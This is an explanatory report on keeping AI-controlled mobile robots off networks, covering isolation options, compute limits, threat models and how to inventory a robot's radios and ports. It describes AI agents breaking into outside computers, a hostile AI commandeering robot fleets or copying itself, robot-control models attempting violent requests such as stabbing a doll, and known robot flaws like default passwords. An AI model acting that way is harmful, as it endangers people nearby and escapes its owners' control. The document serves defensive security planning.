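# Keeping mobile AI robots off the network: staged isolation, checked data transfer and the safety case for it

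## What a robot uses a network for, and what it can do without one

A mobile robot is a machine that moves itself through a space and acts on it, such as a floor cleaner, a warehouse cart, a four-legged inspection robot or a humanoid. For decades engineers programmed these machines for one narrow routine or steered them by hand. In the past few years developers have begun to put large AI models in control, so that a person can ask for something in ordinary words and the software works out the movements. Researchers use the term "embodiment" for giving an AI system sensors and motors through which it acts on the physical world.

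Many mobile AI robots keep a data connection to their maker, their owner or both. One proposed safeguard is to cut or restrict this connection. The robot stays off open networks, data passes to and from it through one-way links and checks, and the owner widens access only as evidence of safe behaviour builds up. Nobody seems to have published a complete scheme like this, so a designer has to assemble one from industrial security, vehicle security and what robot makers already do. The first step is to identify what the connection does now, because an isolated robot will need another way to do those things or have to go without them.

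### Inside the robot

Sensors measure the surroundings and the robot's own body. *Introducing Helix 02*, a January 2026 announcement from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, describes cameras in the head and palms, fingertip sensors that register a force of three grams, and proprioception (readings of the robot's own joints). Wheeled robots often add lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Motor controllers are small circuits that turn a target position into current at a joint or wheel. The main computer sits between the sensors and the motor controllers. The AI model, a large file of numbers called parameters or weights, runs on this computer or on a remote one connected over a network.

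*Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025), written for the chipmaker NVIDIA, divides a humanoid's software into four layers. The bottom layer connects sensors and motors to the layers above. The second controls movement in real time, where any delay is dangerous. The third handles perception and motion planning, which can take slightly longer. The top layer does the reasoning needed to interpret a scene, handle language and plan a whole task. The higher the layer, the more delay it can tolerate.

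A robot foundation model is a large general-purpose model trained to control robots across many tasks. The most common kind today is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists text, images and the robot's proprioceptive readings as inputs, and robot actions in the form of numerical values as the output. The motors carry out these actions, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

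### Five uses of the connection

The network use most specific to AI is remote inference, where inference means running a trained model on new input. A robot can run the model on its own computer (on-board inference) or send images to a remote server, which runs the model and sends back commands or a plan (cloud inference). Google offers its newest robot planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to developers through its hosted services, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026).

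A robot can also use a network for remote operation, in which a person watches through its cameras and steers it, or supervises and steps in. Buyers of NEO, a household humanoid from 1X, can schedule remote expert supervision for tasks the robot does not know, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Some suppliers reject remote operation. SoftBank Robotics America, which supplies commercial cleaning robots, has switched it off on every machine it deploys, saying that it gives attackers more to target.

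The third use is updates to software, maps and model weights. SoftBank normally sends these over the 4G cellular network. That is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it has removed remote entry paths into its robots, because a link that can replace a robot's software is a way in, even if the company guards it well.

Robots also export logs and training data. A floor cleaner's task report is tiny, but a humanoid's camera recordings are much larger. In its launch note for the Figure 03 robot, Figure describes a short-range radio link at 10 gigabits a second, which lets the whole fleet send back terabytes for further training. At that rate one terabyte takes about 13 minutes. Over a cellular link sending 10 megabits a second (an assumed but ordinary figure), it would take about nine days. A maker that wants video from its robots therefore has to provide equipment for sending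 it, which anyone can see in the specification.

The last use is the emergency stop, where a person or a supervising computer uses the network to order the robot to halt. If that order can travel only by radio, it won't reach the robot when the radio link fails. Ando's *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, a preprint from Panasonic's research centre in Singapore, therefore leaves final authority to stop with the robot's own controllers.

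### Four degrees of isolation

"Offline" can mean several different arrangements. The terms below come from industrial and office security, and their order is for convenience and doesn't follow a standard.

An air gap is the strictest of the four options. The system has no wired or wireless connection to outside networks, so people have to carry any data in or out on physical media. A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only, typically with a light transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. If the diode points outward, the robot can report continuously, but no data can come back. On a site-only network, the robot exchanges data with machines in the same building, and the building's robot network has no route to the internet. Filtered internet access is the least strict. The robot can reach outside servers, but a firewall or private network limits which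 ones and for what purposes.

| | Remote inference | Remote operation | Updates | Logs and training data | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered internet access | From approved servers | Possible if the owner allows it | Over the network | Over the network | Over the network, plus on the robot |
| Site-only network | From a server in the building | By staff in the building | Carried to a site server, then over the local network | To storage in the building | Over the local network, plus on the robot |
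| Outward data diode | None | Watching only | By hand | Live, outward | On the robot |
| Air gap around the robot | None | None | By hand | By hand | On the robot |

SoftBank's cleaning robots come closest to the top row. According to SoftBank, they send task reports to the cloud and receive updates from it, but store their maps and make navigation and safety decisions locally. SoftBank says this lets them keep working when the internet fails. A buyer should therefore not assume that a robot able to work offline stays offline.

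In the site-only row, the robots' network has no link outside the building, so the air gap runs around the building instead of around each machine. The robots can share a large server, a store of recordings and a human supervisor. However, one fault can affect several robots, and the designer has to keep a whole building of computers off the internet instead of one.

### Import and export

"Upload" and "download" cause confusion in discussions of these boundaries because people use each word for data moving in either direction. When Figure writes that its robots "upload" data, the data leaves the robot, but when a technician "uploads" a new model to a robot, data enters it. Engineers who program factory controllers have long said "download" for sending a program from their own computer into the machine, where a phone user would say "upload". Two people can therefore sign a rule such as "no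 uploads without approval" and take it to forbid opposite things, which may leave one direction unguarded.

The terms import and export avoid this because they are defined relative to the isolated system. Import moves data into it and export moves data out, whoever is speaking and whichever machine starts the transfer. For example, loading new weights is an import, and copying out camera footage for retraining is an export. Cloud inference requires both several times a second, because images go out and commands come in. A diode in either direction therefore rules it out.

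### Whether the model fits

What an isolated robot can do depends first on whether its AI model fits in the computer it carries. Take a model with 7 billion parameters, the size of the larger half of Figure's first Helix model. Developers commonly store each parameter in 2 bytes:

7,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 14 gigabytes (GB)

Some robot computers have more memory than the 14 GB such a model needs, and others have less. NVIDIA sells its Jetson Thor module with 128 GB or 64 GB, and either leaves plenty of room for camera images and the rest of the software. The Jetson T2000, due in the first quarter of 2027, has 16 GB, according to the Korean article *엔비디아, 차세대 로봇용 AI 컴퓨터 공개…휴머노이드 시장 공략* (박, 2026). The model would leave only 2 GB for everything else, which is too little in practice. The entry-level Jetson Orin Nano 2, expected in the first half of 2027, has 8 GB, according to *英伟达发布全新机器人计算机*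 (2026), from the Chinese outlet 智东西. The model would fit there only if its developers compressed it. Storing each parameter in half a byte, a format that Jetson Thor's hardware handles directly, shrinks the model from 14 GB to 3.5 GB, usually with some loss of accuracy.

The larger modules therefore have enough memory to run a mid-sized VLA offline, and makers are designing robots for this. NVIDIA's reference humanoid, the Agile ONE SN, is 1.40 metres tall, weighs 40 kilograms and computes on an on-board Jetson Thor, according to NDTV Profit's *NVIDIA's Latest Robotics Breakthrough Aims To Take Humanoid Robots From Simulation* (2026). It is due in early 2027.

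### Whether it is fast enough

An ordinary model has to read nearly all its parameters from memory to produce an output. Maheshwari gives Jetson Thor's memory speed as 273 GB a second, so a 7-billion-parameter model that takes up 14 GB needs about 51 milliseconds (ms) for the reading alone. If an arm needs 50 commands a second to move smoothly, each command has to be ready within 20 ms. A model this size that produces one command per pass would take at least two and a half times that long, even without a network.

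One remedy for a slow model is to have it output many commands in each pass. For example, if the arm takes 50 commands a second and the model produces 50 at once, the model has a full second to prepare the next batch. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* reports that the first version of Google's on-device model took 250 ms for the full cycle from perception to action. If that robot also ran at 50 commands a second, each pass would have to supply at least 13 commands to keep the arm moving.

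However, the last command in the batch is based on a camera image at least a second old, and a robot walking at one metre a second has moved a metre by then. The plan doesn't account for a child who steps out in the meantime, so the robot also needs a faster, lower-level process running alongside it.

The other remedy is to split the model into networks that run at different speeds. Figure's *Helix*, the February 2025 announcement of the first version, describes two networks running entirely on the robot, each on its own low-power graphics processor. The larger has 7 billion parameters and, 7 to 9 times a second, condenses camera images, the robot's state and the instruction into a list of numbers that represents the current goal. The smaller, with 80 million parameters, reads the latest list along with fresh images and sends out targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a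 second. Helix 02 added a third network below these, with 10 million parameters, which handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

The model sizes are consistent with their deadlines. The reading times below assume 2 bytes per parameter and Jetson Thor's memory speed. They are only a rough guide, because Figure's own hardware may differ.

| Network | Parameters | Size | Time to read once | Time available per step |
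|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and language | 7 billion | 14 GB | 51 ms | 111 to 143 ms |
| Movement | 80 million | 160 MB | 0.6 ms | 5 ms |
| Balance and contact | 10 million | 20 MB | 0.07 ms | 1 ms |

If a message takes 100 ms to reach a server and return, a moderate assumption, the balance network misses 100 steps in that time and the movement network misses 20. A faster server would not help, because the delay comes from the message's travel time. The scene-and-language network would miss about one step, which it might well tolerate, but moving it off the robot would still create a problem in Figure's design. During training, the company built in a time offset between this network and the movement network to match the delay they would have on the robot. A cloud link would make that delay longer and, worse, irregular, so the movement network would be working under conditions that its training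 did not include.

Irregular network delay is a stronger argument than average delay for keeping fast control on board. A one-second batch of commands easily covers an average delay but runs out during a three-second dropout in a lift shaft. A wheeled robot can then brake, but a humanoid that has stopped receiving balance commands falls over. A command that arrives late can also be worse than none, because the scene may have changed since it was computed. Ando proposes that every instruction from a higher layer carry an expiry time, 500 ms in one example, after which the robot discards it.

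### Why planning goes to the cloud

Planning, by contrast, can be slower, and larger models tend to do it better. Taking two seconds to decide to clear the table before loading the dishwasher does no harm. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB, more memory than the biggest Jetson Thor has. Maheshwari reports that a language model of that size, which must have been compressed to fit, ran on the module at 12.64 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. An 8-billion-parameter model ran at 150.8. At those rates, a 100-token plan takes about eight seconds with the large model and under one with the small. NVIDIA ran up to eight requests at once in these tests, so a single plan may take longer.

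Power also limits what a robot can compute on board. Jetson Thor can draw 130 watts, or about one kilowatt-hour over an eight-hour shift, from the same battery that moves the robot's legs. A data centre isn't limited by a battery, and it can run models far larger than any a robot could carry.

Ando proposes dividing the work by timescale. The cloud handles jobs that last from seconds to days, such as long-range reasoning and training. Computers on the site (the edge) handle jobs that last from milliseconds to seconds, including running a VLA and checking its proposals. The robot handles whatever must happen within microseconds to tens of milliseconds. The paper reports no trial of this arrangement, but the arithmetic above leads to much the same division. The middle layer matters most for isolation, because a server in the building can run a bigger planner than the robot can, with a fraction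 of the cloud's delay and no route to the internet.

### What a robot loses offline

Google's current models show what a robot can still do without a network and what it loses. Parada presents three: a VLA for whole humanoids and two-armed robots, the planner ER 2, and a more compact VLA called On-Device 2. Google built On-Device 2 for robots without a dependable connection. Google DeepMind claims that it is competitive with larger models on tasks like those in its training, but says it is limited on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints. The model card lists neither its memory needs nor its speed, so anyone planning to use it has to measure both.

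That card should also worry the designer of an offline mobile robot because Google evaluated On-Device 2 mainly on stationary two-armed robots and places the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control outside the model's current scope. Google also recommends pairing any VLA with an embodied reasoning model, the family to which ER 2 belongs, to judge whether an instruction is safe. Parada says ER 2 detects when people are near and brings the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. A robot that relies on the hosted planner for this loses a layer of protection when its owner disconnects it. Smaller reasoning models can run on board, and Maheshwari names one, NVIDIA's 7-billion-parameter Cosmos Reason. The owner would have to test whether it does that safety job as well as ER 2 before disconnecting the robot.

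Isolation also removes remote helpers, which matters because current robots still fail often. In September 2026 Figure tested its newest model, Helix 2.5, on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes from which it had collected no data. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the model succeeded in 56% of trials, against 9% for an otherwise identical model that had not first trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. A trial was a success only if the robot finished the whole task without any human intervention for safety. Figure ran the test itself and was not studying isolation, but it used one fixed version of the model for each task and adjusted nothing between homes, which is how an air-gapped robot would have to work. This suggests that a frozen model in an unfamiliar home fails a little under half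 the time. A connected NEO could have a remote expert available for such a task, but an isolated robot needs someone in the room or a safe way to give up.

The loss that takes longest to notice is learning across the fleet, meaning all the robots that share a software version, a supplier or a control service. Suppose a certain kind of glass door confuses a robot once in 1,000 hours of work. A hundred connected robots will together encounter the problem about every ten hours, and their maker can correct it for all of them within days. A single isolated robot will encounter it after some months of daily shifts, and its maker will learn of it only if someone exports the log.

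How much this matters depends on the model. Infobae notes that Helix 02 relied on data from the same places where the robot would later work, so an owner who wanted that performance behind an air gap would have to export recordings of the site or train on the premises. Helix 2.5 relies less on such data. On-Device 2 partly avoids the problem, since Google says it can adapt to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples, which a site could record itself. After such training, it reached a 76% success rate on one robot and 53% on another. This local training improves performance on particular tasks, but it doesn't cover what other robots have encountered elsewhere since the last import.

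## Deciding what the isolation is meant to prevent

A disconnected robot loses remote planning, outside help and whatever other robots have learned. Whether isolation is worth those losses depends on which harm the owner fears, because a barrier that prevents one harm can still allow another. For example, an outward data diode keeps hostile commands away from a hospital's robots but lets their camera footage stream out of the building all day.

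### Five threats

People who argue for isolation usually want to guard against one or more of five threats, and they often don't distinguish between them. The list here is provisional and doesn't follow any standard.

Hijacking is the threat most people think of. An outsider gets commands or altered software into many robots at once, perhaps through the maker's control service or through a flaw that all the machines share, as several commercial models have had. The attack depends on importing data to the robots. An attacker who wants to steer them live also needs to receive their video, but can order them to drive forward without it.

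A networked AI system might also use robots as tools, with a general model on a remote server operating a robot much as it would operate a web browser. Nobody has to break in, since the owner may have granted access for some harmless purpose. Like any cloud inference, this requires repeated export and import.

The robot's own AI might reach outside systems. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers, and a model on a robot could in principle try the same over any connection the robot has. The model would need export to send requests and, for nearly everything useful, import to receive the replies.

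If the maker ships a faulty model as an update, every robot that installs it acquires the same defect, with no attacker involved. A barrier against outsiders won't catch the file, because it arrives by a route the owner has approved. Isolation can, however, slow the spread. Suppose a maker has 1,000 robots. Over the internet, it can install the faulty version on all of them overnight. If technicians instead carry the file to 50 robots a day, a fault that appears within two days will have reached 100. A fault that takes a month to appear will have reached all 1,000 either way.

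The fifth threat is leaked sensor data. A robot in a home or a hospital records rooms, faces and routines, and a leak depends only on data leaving the robot.

The table assumes that each barrier works as designed, with no forgotten radio or cable.

| Threat | Data flow it depends on | Air gap around the robot | Outward data diode | Site-only network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders hijack a fleet | Import | Stops remote hijacking. Intruders must reach each robot or tamper with what staff carry in | Same as the air gap | Slows it. Intruders need a way into the building's network |
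| A networked AI uses robots as tools | Both, repeatedly | Stops it | Stops the steering, but the AI can still watch | Stops an outside AI, but not one on the site's own server |
| The robot's own AI reaches outside systems | Export, plus import for replies | Stops it | Slows it. Messages leave but no replies return | Stops it at the building's edge. Machines inside stay within reach |
| A bad update changes every robot | Import by an approved route | Slows it | Slows it | Slows it between sites, but not within one |
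| Sensor data leaks | Export | Stops live leaks and slows the rest, since people still carry recordings out | Leaves it untouched | Stops live leaks to outsiders, but not copying by people on site |

None of the three barriers stops a bad update, because any robot that accepts updates has a route by which a bad one can enter. The diode column also shows why the owner has to rank the threats before buying equipment. An outward diode, which lets data leave but not enter, might suit a factory worried about sabotage, but it would not keep a clinic's patient data from leaking out.

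### RAND's argument

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, project in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that robots will far outnumber the US federal workforce, including soldiers, this decade. They count self-driving cars and drones as robots. All of these machines run software that someone might break into, and the more a robot can physically do, the more an intruder can do with it.

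Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, could make it easier to find the flaws. It could also run many hijacked machines at once, each acting intelligently without a human operator. A robot that moves freely, handles objects skilfully and carries a computer large enough to run such a model would then be "one software update or hack away" from acting against the people around it. Because the robot is already inside the home or the refinery, Vermeer and colleagues call this an insider threat, the security term for a trusted employee who turns on the organisation.

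The attacker in their scenarios may be a lone criminal who wants to hurt someone without being there, an organised group, a hostile state, or an AGI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Their worst example is a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. It would endanger the million people who live or work in the area and disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity.

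They offer nine example policies for mobile robots. These bear most directly on isolation:

- Keep AGI out of the software that controls robots. Narrower AI, specialised for navigation and the task, would run the machine, although an AGI could help to produce it. A companion rule would bar AGI from building or downloading robot controllers unless a human authorises and supervises the work.
- Ban wireless reception except from authorised control sources. Passengers in a self-driving car could still use their own devices, so long as these have no link to the vehicle's systems.
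- Allow software updates only by wire, at authorised charging stations, while the robot is at rest. Vermeer and colleagues expect this to make updates regular, to keep a faulty one from taking effect in the middle of a task, and to make it harder for anyone to slip in malicious code.
- Require a secure, encrypted wireless channel that only authorised humans can use, so that they can direct a robot away from danger much as air traffic controllers direct pilots.

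The remaining policies would limit speed, range of motion and torque, or require the robot to have a receiver for keep-away signals, a receiver for remote shutdown, and a beacon that broadcasts its location and state.

A robot built to this list would not have an air gap. It would carry a radio for its human controllers and probably receivers for the keep-away and shutdown signals, and each of these would let someone change the robot's behavior from a distance. Vermeer and colleagues accept this because they want people to be able to regain control of a malfunctioning or hijacked machine. A designer who prefers a strict air gap gives up that remote control and has to arrange for someone to be close enough to stop the robot.

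Updating by wire doesn't by itself slow the spread of a bad update, either. If every robot docks each night at an authorised station, and the stations are online, a faulty version can reach the whole fleet by morning. Protecting the fleet from the maker's own mistakes requires a delay between updating one robot and the next, because the cable only protects against outsiders.

The ban on AGI is hard to apply because AGI is a level of ability, which nobody can determine by inspecting a software file. Their principle of "least functionality", borrowed from computer security, is more useful to a designer. Under this principle, the robot has only the sensors, joints, force and computing power that its job requires, and anyone who wants to add more must justify it.

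Vermeer and colleagues have doubts about restrictions, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They find few if any sweeping restrictions that would not hurt the economy. In most settings they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, which they think existing security practice could contain if properly applied. They also worry about enforcement, since malicious builders would ignore a ban, law-abiding ones might satisfy its wording but sidestep its purpose, and there may soon be too many robots to inspect. They therefore reserve outright bans for extreme cases, such as weaponised AGI robots in civilian hands. Their paper describes scenarios without estimating how likely any of them is, so an owner can't use it to work out how much usefulness to give up.

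### Isola's argument

RAND's worst case requires AGI, but Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, describes a change that could come with models already on sale. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) argues that robots have acquired intelligence slowly because engineers fit a model to each type of machine and run it on board. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude, needs no such fitting and controls the robot from the cloud. The robot needs no new sensors, motors or processors, and at most a software update that passes its sensor readings to the model and the model's commands to its motors. Any robot with an internet connection could then become a tool for a general model. Isola presumes that users would permit this link, but he adds in a note that it could be vulnerable to hacks.

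He concedes that robots run by LLMs still perform far worse than purpose-built systems. They respond slowly and may be less reliable where safety is at stake. He suspects engineers will overcome both limits.

Isola and RAND disagree about which part of the robot makes it dangerous. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND want to restrict the onboard computer. Isola thinks only the connection matters and the onboard computer hardly does, because the intelligence is elsewhere. If he is right, a cheap robot with an ordinary processor is no safer than an expensive one if its body can do as much.

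### Can a general model run a robot?

In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran an early test in which two teams each had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. It randomly assigned eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, to teams of four, and let only one team use Claude, its AI model. The teams first used the manufacturer's controller, then their own control program, and finally tried to have the robot fetch the ball on its own. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six, and that the team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks both finished.

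Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude trusted wrong information from the internet, discarded the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. The team with Claude connected much sooner. It then told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres ahead, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. Anthropic acknowledges that two teams on one day is a very small sample. The participants were also staff who use Claude every day, so they were not typical users.

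At the time, Claude Opus 4.1, the model that helped the team, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck making the connection. In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) ran the newer Claude Opus 4.7 without a human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that allow a full comparison, the team without Claude had needed 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181, while Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. Opus 4.7 still failed to bring back the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball, but then pushed it with too little control.

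Designers can therefore no longer count on an awkward, badly documented interface to give a robot some protection from casual misuse. However, a person had to plug in the cable every time, and Ilie and colleagues did not test whether Opus 4.7 could have reached the robot without this help.

Three weeks later, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of connecting a model to a robot. It tested twelve models from several companies, mostly in simulation, on simple balancing problems, a robotic arm, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. A model could set the motor forces itself, write a program to do so, train a controller by trial and error, or give commands such as "walk forward" to a controller that someone else had already trained.

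Models that controlled the joints directly mostly failed. The researchers estimate that live control of a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second. The models managed 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too few, so the researchers paused the simulation while a model worked out its next command. Even so, no model ever got the humanoid up from the floor. With direct control of the arm's movements, the best model completed 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks.

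The models did much better when they directed a ready-made controller. The best one scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks when it could give the four-legged robot walking commands. Success with the arm also rose sharply when a VLA proposed each movement and the LLM accepted, changed or replaced it. On familiar tasks, however, every LLM did worse than the VLA alone, partly because the LLMs overrode good proposals. They helped only on unfamiliar tasks that defeated the VLA, and only the strongest model solved a significant share of those.

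On a real Go2, one model classed a bin to the left of its aiming mark as out of the way, walked the robot into it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Another detected its target's reflection in a glass door and ran the robot at the door until someone stopped it. None of the models completed a full loop of the office corridors.

These results are less reassuring than the failures suggest, because commercial four-legged robots commonly have walking controllers available. Delay prevents a remote model from balancing a robot, but the model can still tell the robot where to go and leave the balancing to the walking controller. The interface that accepts simple orders therefore needs at least as much protection as the one that sets motor currents, even though it looks less dangerous. Berman and colleagues likewise conclude that a safety evaluation must count the model's level of access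 as part of the system.

Newer models have since become better at slow work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can specify a gripper's positions itself, without a separate robotics model. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that it briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models. But it stops for seconds at a time to plan its next move. In trials described in Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. When it controlled a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second, the run lasted five seconds.

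The newest humanoid test shows a similar split. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), nine models wrote code to operate a simulated G1, while a separate controller kept it balanced (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). In every navigation trial, all nine walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. But together they got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 trials across ten tasks.

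The other limit Isola mentions is reliability, which reassures customers more than it does security designers. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* tested whether models could fly a drone through an office to find and follow a person. The testing firm Andon Labs built a reference system for comparison, with help from AI coding agents. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched that system on four of five component skills in its best runs but on only three on average, and it flew a real drone into a wall it mistook for a doorway. A buyer would reject such a machine, but an attacker with access to 1,000 robots might still find it useful, because an order that works on one in ten works on 100 of them.

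A finding that a model can't use a certain robot may also become outdated even if no new model is released. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by the evaluation firm Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With software that let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, with a median time of 4 minutes.

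Better information can have a similar effect. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 the exact positions of objects in a simulated kitchen benchmark and let it try repeatedly, and it solved 84.9% of 120 tasks. Berman and colleagues drew their kitchen tasks from the same benchmark but supplied camera images instead of positions, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference in results suggests that a leaked site map marking the positions of objects could make a robot there easier to misuse.

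Isola's claim already holds for slow work that tolerates errors, on robots that have good controllers of their own, but it is still a prediction for fast or delicate work.

### An AI can already act through people

One objection to isolating robots is that a networked AI can still act in the physical world by paying or persuading people, which a data diode doesn't prevent.

But people take time to recruit, and they may ask questions, refuse or go to the police. Robots offer less resistance. An AI that wants 1,000 people to act at the same moment has to persuade them all, whereas a single flaw in a control service might give it that many robots. Running the model need not cost much either. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), a test by the data company Toloka, puts the cost of having Astra control a two-armed robot at about $5 an episode.

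This reply works for large-scale harm but much less well for a single act, which needs only one accomplice. An AI that can persuade people might also persuade a technician to plug in a laptop, which is the physical help that Opus 4.7 needed.

An owner who disconnects ten robots because of Isola's argument makes the people near them safer, but barely reduces the number of robots that a networked AI could use, because everybody else's stay online. Reducing that number substantially would take a rule that applies to most owners, and RAND's doubts about enforcement would fully apply to such a rule.

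### The model on board may itself behave badly

An air gap has no effect on what a robot does to the person standing next to it. Robocurve connected models to a pair of robot arms and asked them in plain language to do dangerous things, such as stab a baby doll. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports that Astra attempted 97 of 100 requests and refused none, although such models consistently refuse harmful requests in a chat window. Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 20 of its 100 trials, all involving the doll. MolmoAct2, an open-source robotics model, attempted every request.

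This can happen without a network attack, because anyone who can give orders to an isolated robot can make the same requests. Isolation may increase the risk, because it cuts the robot off from safety checks that run on a remote server. The models small enough to run on board may also have weaker safeguards. MolmoAct2 is only one example, but an owner should test whether a model refuses such requests before choosing it to run offline.

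Defenders of isolation can accept all of this, since the barrier is meant to contain the model. A badly behaved model behind a working air gap can't recruit other robots, copy itself to a server or break into a bank, so it can harm only what its one body can reach. Reducing that harm takes other measures. RAND's limits on speed, range of motion and torque are a good start, if they are built into hardware or a separate controller that the model can't alter.

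### A capable robot offline or a simple robot online

The strongest objection comes from RAND's own list of dangers. An owner who gives up cloud planning but wants the same performance has to put a bigger computer and a better model on the robot. This produces a mobile, dexterous machine with a lot of onboard computing power, which is close to the combination that Vermeer and colleagues fear most. They point out that a robot without the hardware to run a large model is likely to be less useful to an attacker who has AGI.

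For now, model size limits how dangerous an offline robot can be. Williams notes that Astra is far too large to run on board, so an offline robot carries a much weaker model than a connected one can use. This limit will weaken as developers fit more ability into smaller models. Running the large model on a server in the building also avoids it. This keeps the computing power out of the robot's body but lets one intruder or fault reach every robot on the site.

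A more lasting reply is that RAND's catastrophe requires many robots to turn hostile at once. Suppose an intruder needs half an hour of physical access to take over one isolated robot. Taking over 1,000 of them would require 500 hours at the machines, spread across every site that has one, and somebody would probably notice. If the same robots were online, one intrusion into their control service might be enough. More onboard computing power increases the harm each robot can do, and a network connection increases the number of robots that can do it together. This reply is weakest when the robots need updates, because technicians could carry a corrupted file to every site and the intruder would not have to visit any of them.

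Suppose a hospital wants to move supplies between wards. It could buy slow wheeled carts with no arms and leave them online. Someone who hijacked the carts could block corridors, bump into people and film patients. The hospital could instead buy offline humanoids that open doors and unpack boxes. A fault or a malicious order could lead to a serious injury, but probably in only one room at a time. If the doors open automatically and nurses can unpack the boxes, the principle of least functionality favours the carts. If the job needs hands, the hospital has a strong reason to keep the machines offline and pay for the staff this requires.

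RAND's argument and Isola's both count against putting a capable robot online, and some makers are selling that combination because remote help and continual updates make a humanoid more useful. A simple robot kept offline is the safest choice of the four, if it can do the work. But a simple robot can still collect a lot of data. The cart needs cameras to find its way, so a hospital worried mainly about patients' privacy would have reason to take even the cart offline.

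## Finding and closing every channel into the robot

An air gap works only if no radio or cable has been overlooked, and commercial robots have many of both. *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026) reports that the G1 runs its own Wi-Fi access point, so a stranger's laptop may be able to join the robot's network even if the owner never connects the robot to another network.

The designer therefore needs a channel inventory, which lists every way data can enter or leave the robot, with a decision and a test for each. The procedure below adapts equipment inventories from industrial security and adds lessons from flaws in robots already on sale. It doesn't come from a robot standard.

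### Listing the channels

1. Collect the manual, the specification sheet and the radio certification papers. Write down every radio they mention, including Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, cellular, short-range tag readers and the link to the hand controller.
2. Open the robot and photograph every circuit board. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a teardown of the G1 began with a casing that showed no electronics at all. Inside, researchers found exposed connectors meant for factory debugging.
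3. Switch the robot on and list the programs that communicate. Some will use a radio already on the list for a purpose the manual leaves out.
4. List everything that connects to the robot occasionally, such as the charging dock, the companion phone app, the maintenance laptop, memory sticks and other robots.
5. List every account through which the supplier or the owner can reach the robot, and who holds the passwords.

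Older warehouse robots show why it is worth reading the manual carefully. The MiR100 and MiR200 came with a built-in access point already switched on, and GCVE's *CVE-2020-10269* records that the manufacturer's guides gave its default name and password.

As a cross-check, the designer can go through the robot layer by layer. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, divide a humanoid into seven layers, from the motors up to its interactions with people. They point out that humanoids work where anyone can walk up to them, so having to be nearby hinders an attacker less than it would if the machine were in a locked server room. The channels to list at the top layer include cameras and microphones, which can carry instructions into the robot but can't be removed because it needs them to work.

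### Remove, disconnect or disable

The owner can close each channel by removing the part, disconnecting it, or switching it off in software. Switching it off is easiest but gives the weakest evidence that the channel is closed, because an intruder who gains full control of the robot's computer can switch it back on.

An update may undo an owner's change to a security setting, even without an intruder. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* reports that every Yarbo robotic lawnmower had the same administrator password, and that owners could change it but each update restored the original. The mower weighs over 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), carries blades and connects by both Wi-Fi and 4G.

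Removing a radio from the robot prevents any software from operating it. A photograph of the empty socket is evidence that a non-specialist can check, and it remains valid until someone opens the robot again. A radio that is only switched off in software needs a new test after every update, so a robot with monthly updates needs twelve tests a year for each such radio.

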